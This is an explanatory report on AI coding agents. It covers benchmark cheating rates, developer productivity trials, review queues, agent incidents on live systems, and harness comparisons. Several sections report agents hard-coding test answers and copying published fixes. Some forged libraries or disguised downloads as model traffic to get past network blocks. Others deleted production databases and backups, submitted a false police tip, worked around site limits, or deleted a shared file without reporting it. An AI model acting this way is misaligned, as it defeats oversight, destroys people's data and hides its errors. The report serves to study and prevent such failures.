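An agent that returns 2 for two particular dates may have misunderstood the bug. If it knows the calculation is still wrong and hard-codes the answer to pass the test, it is cheating. The hotel loses money either way, but cheating weakens the case for automatic checks more, because that case assumes the agent fixes the errors they find. An agent that cheats hides an error the check had exposed, and it has the most reason to cheat on tasks it can't solve.

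The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

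Gray Swan's definition covers more than gaming tests, so the rates are not the share of code patches that involve cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The order of the leading models is also uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 4% and 63% is too large to be due to chance. An average of 4% could come from occasional cheating across all scenarios or from an agent that cheats every time in one scenario out of 25. The second pattern would matter a great deal to anyone whose work resembles that scenario. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

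A high score on a well-guarded benchmark doesn't show that a model is honest. Opus 5 came first on SWE-Bench Pro V2, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 94.9%, but cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

Cheating is hard to count. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read the records of runs, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judges by planting loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks, so a program can detect when an agent uses one.

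### Which checks reduce cheating

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Agents that still cheated searched the web for solutions less and probed the test equipment more. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this could be chance because each model ran each task only once per condition.

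Hidden tests make it harder to write code for the test alone. An agent that doesn't know which dates a test uses can't add code just for those dates. A team can get the same effect by holding back some of its tests or generating new ones after the agent has finished. The hidden tests must still cover the whole change, as the example of the useless cache shows. Agents can also edit the tests they see, so SWE-Bench Pro V2 restores the relevant test files before grading.

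Hidden tests don't stop an agent from looking up the answer, which the US standards agency NIST calls "solution contamination". Before Dan and colleagues restricted network access, a frontier model had copied the published solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it could still solve only 237 of them, so about a third of those successes had depended on access to the answer. V2 lets the agent reach only the server that runs its model, and the researchers deleted the part of each repository's history that contained the fix. Finding a published fix might be welcome in everyday work, but it counts as cheating in a benchmark meant to test whether the agent can write the fix itself.

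Closing the network led to new kinds of cheating. Some agents that couldn't download a library forged one on their machine, and Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a download request as traffic to its own model. V2 therefore copies only the agent's code changes to a fresh machine and runs the tests there. Forged libraries that had passed on the agent's machine failed on the new one. A team can do the same by running its final tests on a machine that the agent has never been able to change.

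A fake library inside the patch would still be there after the move, so Dan and colleagues also search the patches for imitations. Catching that kind of cheating requires a reviewer who didn't write the code. Almost anyone who reads the hotel patch will notice two dates written into a billing calculation. But FrontierCode's rule that the agent's own test must fail on the old code would not expose them, because a test that uses the same two dates satisfies the rule.

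The review also has to change what the agents do next, as Sumner's stricter reviews did in Bun's port. But Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that rejecting a cheat gives little protection once other agents have seen it, so a team that runs several agents should also keep the others from reading the rejected patch.

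## Whether agents save time: METR's developer studies and the code review queue

Better tests and careful reviewers keep bad patches out, but both take time. An agent that writes a change in ten minutes may save no time if a developer then spends two hours understanding and repairing it. People who say that agents make developers faster may mean that each task takes less time, that a team finishes more changes, or that its work is worth more. One of these can improve without the others. For example, a team might finish twice as many changes without doing more valuable work, because agents make it easy to build things that few people want.

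### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence on time per task, a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. In the trial, 16 developers worked through 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers first described each task and predicted how long it would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, splitting the same work into more pieces couldn't make AI look faster. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

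The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

Screen recordings show that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and their projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines. The result is therefore weak evidence about new projects or unfamiliar code, and the models are long out of date. Even so, the developers' estimate of the time saved was 39 percentage points away from the measured result, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

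### Why the second trial was less reliable

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long tasks took.

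The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI can finish in two hours each. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of two-thirds. But the larger figure is misleading too if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on either of the long tasks.

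The first trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Time was also harder to record in the second trial, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial measured, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

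### More pull requests, but how much more value?

Later studies mostly count pull requests instead of hours. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They compared the output of engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January with an estimate of what those engineers would have produced without it, based on the records of colleagues who never used one. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, and the gain had not clearly faded after four months. However, the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and all three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

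*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company placed no limit on AI use. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting up their work.

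Some of that increase came from changes across the whole company. He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same month, and estimate that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April. Two methods that account for people adopting the tool at different times put the average effect over the whole period lower, at about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, which fits METR's first trial, where AI didn't help developers who knew a large, mature codebase well.

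Pull requests don't show whether the extra work was worth doing. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. A researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. Even the lower figures may be too high, since the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect. METR's own staff, who know that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

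In June, a US export control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of them on GitHub to test whether a better model leads to more finished work. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

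The title claims more than this result supports. These developers had merged 93% of their pull requests within a week even before Fable 5 appeared, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 of the pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The merge rate mostly shows whether developers were satisfied with their own agents' work. Hua's count of merged pull requests is more informative because it has no upper limit. Developers who upgraded to a new model merged 2.4% more in the following week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. Hua suspects that people mostly give agents tasks that older models could already do. If so, a better model will increase output only once people give it harder work.

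### How faster writing creates a queue

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Suppose a team's developers write 20 changes a day and its reviewers can check 25. If agents help the developers write 30, the review backlog grows by five changes a day. After 20 working days, 100 changes are in the queue, and a new one waits four days for review. The team can release only 25% more changes than before, even though its developers write 50% more.

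Delays rise well before the reviewers reach their limit, because changes arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to this kind of work. The average wait before a review begins is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

where ρ is the share of review capacity in use, s is the average length of a review, and c measures how much that length varies (the standard deviation divided by the average). The table applies the formula to the team above, with c set to 1.

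| Changes written per day | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 1.3 hours |
| 22 | 88% | 2.3 hours |
| 24 | 96% | 7.7 hours |
| 30 | 120% | keeps growing |

Writing 24 changes a day instead of 20, a 20% increase, makes the wait for review six times as long. Larger changes can also lengthen the wait. If each review took 50% longer, the team could review fewer than 17 changes a day and would fall behind even at the original 20.

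Bartolucci and Vivo also show that AI can reduce the average human work per task and still lengthen the queue. Suppose a task arrives every two hours on average and takes a person exactly one hour. The formula gives an average wait of 30 minutes. With AI, nine tasks in ten need 18 minutes of checking, but the tenth has a hidden fault and takes five hours in all. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 46, but the average wait rises to 63 minutes because other tasks queue behind the faulty one.

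When many changes are waiting, every extra minute spent reviewing one delays all the others, so in this model it makes sense for busy reviewers to check less. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company also checked less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A team can therefore appear to have no queue because its reviewers have stopped checking closely.

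### Surveys paid for by companies that sell the remedy

In November the engineering publication LeadDev released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written, although 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it.

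CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers believe that review is their main problem. The growth in reviewers' workload is credible because He and colleagues found it in a company's own records, but the ranking of review as the top bottleneck has no such support. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates...* (2026) describes another survey, which Coleman Parkes carried out for Undo, a company that sells AI-powered root-cause analysis. Like CodeRabbit's survey, it found the main bottleneck in the area where its sponsor sells a product, in this case debugging, understanding code and maintenance.

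### What teams can do about the queue

The most cautious policy is for a person to review everything. In an earlier report, LeadDev found that 57% of organisations required this for AI-generated code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a guideline that reviewers should read no more than 200 lines an hour to find defects reliably. At that speed, some teams could not read everything. Each engineer on OpenAI's Codex-written product would have had to read 2,300 lines a day, which would take more than 11 hours. Other teams could manage it, though it would take substantial time. The median change at He and colleagues' company would take about 18 minutes.

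A second policy is to match the review to the risk. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that a high-risk change may need independent tests, security checks and review by the code's owner, but that doing this for every change would limit agents to the speed of human readers. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes go out without human review, but that changes to payments, access rights or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person checks that engineer's work until their record improves.

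This is probably the best use of limited attention, but there is little evidence on how well it works, and it depends on recognising which changes are risky. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Harmful changes can also look harmless. In Bun's port, for example, a placeholder value limited how many long file names it could store.

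Having an AI reviewer go first seems an obvious way to save human time, but so far the evidence for it is disappointing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. This doesn't prove that AI review is useless, since the most overloaded developers may be the likeliest to try it. There is also the question of independence. If an agent has misunderstood a request, a reviewer based on the same model may misunderstand it in the same way. (How many bugs a separate evaluator finds is a question for Anthropic's experiments, discussed later.)

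Who deals with the AI's comments may matter more. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey found moving work from the reviewer back to the author among the most helpful strategies. For example, a team can require authors to resolve an AI reviewer's comments before a colleague sees the change. This also discourages people from submitting code they haven't read. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one.

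Teams can also keep changes small. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* collects evidence that large changes wait longer for review, receive less useful comments and hide more defects. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of the others and waited longer for a first review. Splitting a change takes little effort when an agent does it, and it makes review by risk easier because the dangerous part can go to an expert on its own. But it doesn't reduce the total number of lines, and a reviewer who sees only one part may miss a fault in how the parts fit together.

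### Will anyone need to read every line?

Some teams have already stopped reviewing their agents' code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Programmers already rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs. They trust the compiler and test the result. If the checks on agents' work become good enough, reading source code could become just as rare.

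Some evidence points that way. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly while human review declined. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that agents' pull requests in popular repositories were no more likely than people's to contain patterns associated with security problems, and needed no more follow-up work per line.

Neither result shows that review is unnecessary. Reverts reflect only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo, not code that works today but will be hard to change later. The pull requests in popular repositories aren't a test of unreviewed code, because people had reviewed many of them and may have given agents the simpler tasks.

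The comparison with compilers also has a weakness. A compiler translates a program whose meaning is already exact, whereas an agent has to work out what a person meant. If it misunderstands the request and also writes the tests, its tests will check for the wrong behaviour. Someone therefore has to check the result against what the person meant, though not necessarily line by line. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had already shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent.

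Teams will probably stop reading every line of code first where tests are thorough and mistakes are easy to undo, and last where an error could lose money or expose private data. Most teams are badly placed to judge when they can safely stop. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, so the rest could stop reading code without finding out whether this did any harm. Experienced engineers could check with little effort by reading a random sample of the changes that skipped human review and counting the serious faults.

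## Agents acting on live systems: incidents and their prevention

Code review can protect users because a pull request changes nothing until someone merges it, and a team can usually undo a bad merge. When an agent acts directly on a live system, such as a stranger's website or a company's production database, its mistakes take effect at once. Some are easy to reverse, such as renaming a file. Others can be only partly reversed. For example, refunding a wrong charge doesn't undo the overdraft fee that the charge may have caused. Nobody can recover a deleted record that has no copy, or recall a message that someone has read.

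An error rate that a team would accept for patches may therefore be far too high for live systems. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and one in 10,000 destroys something, it will destroy something about once every ten days, with no reviewer to catch the mistake first.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real systems. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and exceeded the limits of its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it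 had reported in July and September. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and it covers only the cases the company had found by then.

The best-known case began on 18 July, during a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled out the form as if it might know something about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

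The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. An error like this is hard to notice because a website usually shows the same thank-you message for a false tip as for a real one, whereas a bad patch may break a test. The test was also badly designed, since it let a model carry out invented tasks on pages that real people rely on. The same behaviour would have harmed nobody on a copy of the website.

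Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is useful when a test fails and the agent tries another repair, but it is a problem when the obstacle is deliberate. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the cut will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Until then, the evaluations can't show how Claude behaves on the live web.

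### Two lost databases

Agents have done more damage inside the companies that use them. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of a startup called PocketOS, wrote on X that an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus, had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the codebase. It used the key to reach and delete the production database, then deleted the backups.

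Crane blamed Cursor and the model, among others, but many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) describes in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). Both sides have a point. The agent had no good reason to delete the data, but if Smith's account is right, any person or program that read the code could have done the same.

In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). The title ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") is how the agent reported its mistake, honestly but too late to save the data. Antipov calls the incident a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can cause.

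These two cases show that a strong model can destroy data during ordinary work, without an attacker or anyone asking for a risky operation. They are too few to establish how often agents do this.

### Why retrying and restoring are not enough

Engineers usually handle a failed operation by retrying it or by rolling the system back to a saved state, called a checkpoint. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues give three reasons why these methods work less well for agents.

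When an ordinary program retries a payment, it sends the same request with an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment service recognise the repeat and ignore it. An agent's model writes each request afresh, so a retry may differ in wording or even content, and a key computed from the original request may no longer match.

Stored information can be intact and still be false. Ordinary integrity checks detect whether a file has changed since the system saved it. Suppose an agent deletes a production database because its notes wrongly identify it as a test copy. The notes pass these checks, and an agent restored with them may delete the database again. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

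Restoring the agent to an earlier step also leaves its effects on other systems in place. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. Restoring the agent would remove its belief that it had asked Turner, but the account would still have the wrong name.

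### How one payment becomes two

Wang and colleagues note that agents restored by current checkpoint systems can repeat payments they have already made. Suppose an agent renews subscriptions, and its harness saves a checkpoint every ten steps. The checkpoint at step 40 records that a customer owes $1,200. The agent successfully charges the customer's card at step 43, but the machine crashes at step 45. The harness correctly restores the saved state from step 40, in which the customer still owes $1,200, so the agent charges the card again and the customer pays $2,400 in total.

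An idempotency key would prevent the second charge only if the harness sent the same key after the crash. Suppose the harness computes the key from the request's text, and the model describes the charge as "Renewal, customer 99" before the crash and "Annual renewal for customer 99" afterwards. The two texts produce different keys, so the payment service accepts both charges. A random key also fails if the harness kept it only in memory.

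A better key identifies the event the customer is paying for, such as "customer 99, renewal due November 2026". Ordinary code can build it from the company's records, so the model's wording doesn't matter. If the agent repeats the request, the payment service receives the same key and returns the result of the first charge. The key has to be specific enough to distinguish one charge from another. If it contained only the customer's number, the service would treat next year's renewal as a repeat of this one.

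The harness can also write a note to permanent storage just before it sends the request. If it finds a note without a recorded result after a crash, it first checks with the payment service whether the request went through.

### Measuring duplicate actions

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related failure, in which a service makes a change but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent can't tell whether to repeat the request. The researchers ran 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing subscriptions and sending wire transfers, in pairs of runs with the same settings, one normal and one with a lost confirmation.

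Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the harness simply retried after an error, 53.3% of their runs with a lost confirmation produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. The rate was 65.6% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.3% for GLM-5.2, so the more capable models had the problem too.

For the Llama models, idempotency keys cut the duplicate rate from 60% to zero for subscription renewals and from 35% to zero for wire transfers. But only three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised the keys, and the duplicate rate across all tasks fell only to 45.4%. When the researchers then made every service recognise repeats and retested Gemini and GLM, the duplicates disappeared. Of the tasks the agents completed in the normal run, they also completed 97.2% after a lost confirmation, up from 33.2%.

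This is a larger improvement than most changes to models or prompts achieve, and it came from the services. A record on the agent's side hardly helped. With a local log of requests, the Llama models still produced duplicates in 51.7% of runs, because the log couldn't show whether the service had acted on a request. (The researchers had deliberately barred this method from querying the services, so it may do better elsewhere.)

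When a team can't modify another company's service, the team's harness can check whether a request has already taken effect before repeating it. The table shows how often Gemini and GLM recovered on four of the tasks, counting only runs whose normal counterpart succeeded.

| When the failure occurred | Simple retry | Retry with keys | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% | 77% |
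| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

A half-finished change is the hardest to repair. Checking the system's state first helped in only one of the four tasks, where the agent had to release a new version of an online service. The agent found the new version already running, so it moved users to that version without installing it again. In a task involving Git, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the harness had no way to remove it. Checking is useful only if the agent can then safely finish or undo the change.

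These results come from simulated services with one failure per run, and 12 tasks are too few for precise estimates. UndoBench computes its keys from the exact contents of a request. This works when the harness repeats a call unchanged, but it may protect less well after a restart, when the model writes the request again.

### Limiting the damage an agent can do

Duplicate protection stops an agent from repeating an action that should happen once. PocketOS needed to prevent an action that should not have happened at all, which engineers mostly do by limiting what an agent can access.

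An isolated environment gives the agent a copy of the repository and simulated versions of other services. Most bug fixes need nothing more, and deleting the environment undoes any mistakes. However, someone has to build and maintain the simulations, and a simulated payment service may accept requests that the real one would reject. Blocking the network also prevents ordinary downloads, which led some agents in SWE-Bench Pro V2 to forge libraries. The isolation must cover every tool, since an agent with a tool connected to the production database can still damage it.

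Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do, even if it misunderstands where it is. An agent can't delete anything with a key that only lets it read a database. It could also use any other key it finds, so a team should first remove keys from its code. Separate keys for each job take time to create and renew, and some services don't offer them. Some tasks will also fail because the key permits too little. Given Claude's persistence, a team should give the agent a simple way to ask for more access, so that it doesn't have to look for another route to finish.

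The most direct way to prevent the mistake Opus 5 made is to keep test and production data apart. The agent's environment should contain no password for the production database. Giving the databases different names is not enough, because an agent can misread a name. A separate, reviewed process can apply the tested change to production. The drawback is that test data is never quite realistic. Copying real customers' records would expose private information, while invented records may not contain the unusual entry that makes a change fail.

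Some jobs require an agent to act on production, and for those a person can approve irreversible actions in advance. Watching the agent work isn't enough if it can delete a database in nine seconds. Approval is practical only if it is rarely needed. If an agent runs 300 commands a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving all of them takes two and a half hours, and the approver will probably soon stop reading them. If only three are irreversible, approving those takes 90 seconds. The request should name the system, the amount of data affected and the latest backup, since the same delete command can be harmless in a test and disastrous in production. The live system itself must block irreversible actions that haven't been approved, because an agent that mistakes production data for test data may not request approval.

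Backups let a team recover data when all other safeguards have failed. A nightly backup can still lose up to a day's work, and more frequent copies cost more to store. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the backups, and the team should practise restoring them to check that they are complete. A company can also delay deletions, for example by hiding deleted data for a week before erasing it. This uses extra storage and may conflict with a customer's request for immediate erasure. Neither backups nor delayed deletion can take back a payment or message the agent has already sent.

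A team can use logs to find out what it needs to repair, provided that the agent can't edit them and somebody looks at them. Reading logs takes more work than storing them, so a simple program could flag every form that an agent submits to a website outside an approved list, for a person to check the same day. The logs may contain passwords or customers' data, so they need protection too.

A team that can't do everything at once should probably start by removing production keys from the agent's environment and protecting the backups. Both measures still work when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, and most of the work is in setting them up. Approvals and daily log checks take people's time for as long as the agent is in use, so they make most sense for the few jobs that need access to production.

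## Same model, different harness: an experiment with reruns

Approvals, narrow credentials and checks before a retry are parts of the harness, the software around the model, and are mainly there to prevent damage. Developers also change the harness to help the agent finish more tasks, and a popular claim is that the harness now matters more than the model. In their survey, Guo and colleagues make the milder argument that harness design increasingly limits agents, alongside the model's own reasoning.

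Two benchmark results seem to support the stronger claim. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) originally reported a spread of 23.8 points between six harnesses running the same models, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) originally reported a spread of 27.4 points between five harnesses running a single model. For comparison, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points in the six months to February 2026.

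Most such comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, but scores vary between runs even when the setup stays the same. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore asked whether swapping the harness changes the results more than rerunning the same one.

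### Three harnesses, seven models and no web access

Liu and Han tested three harnesses that developers use. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else. Its instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens. A run ends if the conversation outgrows the model's context window. OpenCode and Claude Code add separate tools for reading and editing files, and use compaction when the conversation gets long. OpenCode sends about 7,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and Claude Code sends about 16,600.

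The seven models were Claude Opus 5.5 and six cheaper ones, including two from Qwen and two from DeepSeek. All seven attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that developers had estimated would take more than an hour, where a harness seemed most likely to help. Four models also attempted 447 easier tasks, of which the benchmark's tests could grade 445. The researchers left out the remaining eight tasks because grading them requires a public website.

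In early runs the agents had web access, and many used it to look up the answer. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 runs (71%). Among graded runs, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 runs. With web access left on, the experiment would have partly measured how readily each model searched for the fix. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked all outside access except to the model.

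### Most swaps changed no more than a rerun

For four of the models, the table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each one solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is the result of a separate run.

| Model | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
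| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

In the first run with HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode, a gap of 11 points. In the second run, the three harnesses each solved 24 tasks. Each harness beat the others with at least one model, and none led on average.

Two harnesses can solve the same number of tasks without solving the same ones, so Liu and Han counted the tasks whose outcome differed between two runs. At the median, 13% of the hard tasks changed outcome, whether the same harness ran again or a different one ran. Changing the model instead changed the outcome of 26%.

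A harness might still be reliably better at certain tasks. To test this, the researchers looked for cases with the two Qwen models where exactly one of a pair of harnesses succeeded at a task in each of two runs. Of the 12 cases they found, the same harness succeeded both times in five and the success switched to the other harness in seven, about the split expected by chance. Agents in different harnesses also edited much the same files. The overlap (files both runs edited, divided by files either edited) averaged 0.79 between harnesses and 0.80 between reruns, but 0.74 between models.

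On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models. The 90% interval ran from 0.9 points in mini-SWE-agent's favour to 1.2 points in Claude Code's. The average difference is very small, given that one harness's standing instructions are twenty times as long as the other's.

A developer's own harness gave its model little or no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on the hard tasks in Claude Code than in the other two, and on the easier ones its lead was about 2 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek's own harness solved 21 hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the other three solved between 19 and 23. (Models trained heavily on one harness can behave differently, as the later comparison of source code discusses.)

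The model clearly mattered more than the harness in this experiment, contrary to what some have claimed. Switching from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the number of hard tasks solved from about 12 to about 37, far more than any change of harness did. The harness could matter as much as the model when comparing two models of similar strength, but only because both effects would be small.

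### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

"No detectable difference" means little if an experiment could only have detected a huge one. When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree show which is better. On the hard set that is about 6 tasks out of 45. If the harnesses were equally good, each of the six would be equally likely to favour either one, and all six would favour the same harness with a probability of

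2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%

This is just below the usual 5% threshold for a significant result. With five tasks the probability is 6.3%, which is above the threshold. A single pair of runs would therefore count as evidence only if one harness won all six tasks, a lead of 13 points.

For larger sets, a rough formula is enough. If a share d of outcomes differs between two runs of n tasks, and the harnesses are equally good, chance alone moves the measured difference by a typical amount (the standard error) of

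√(d/n)

With d at 14%, the standard error is 5.6 points for 45 tasks and 1.8 points for 445. A real difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error to be detected four times in five, which is 5 points with 445 tasks and 16 points with 45. But two runs that disagree on only 14% of tasks can't differ by 16 points. Liu and Han's exact calculation similarly puts the smallest detectable difference at about 5.2 points with 445 tasks, and shows that 45 tasks are too few to reliably detect any difference at this rate of disagreement.

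Many claimed improvements are smaller than that. The Chinese company Zhipu, for example, advertised that its own harness scored 2.4 points higher than Claude Code. By the same formula, reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,700 tasks, or six runs of the 445 tasks in each harness.

A single run can also show a significant difference that loses significance when a second run is added. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. Over both runs, its lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

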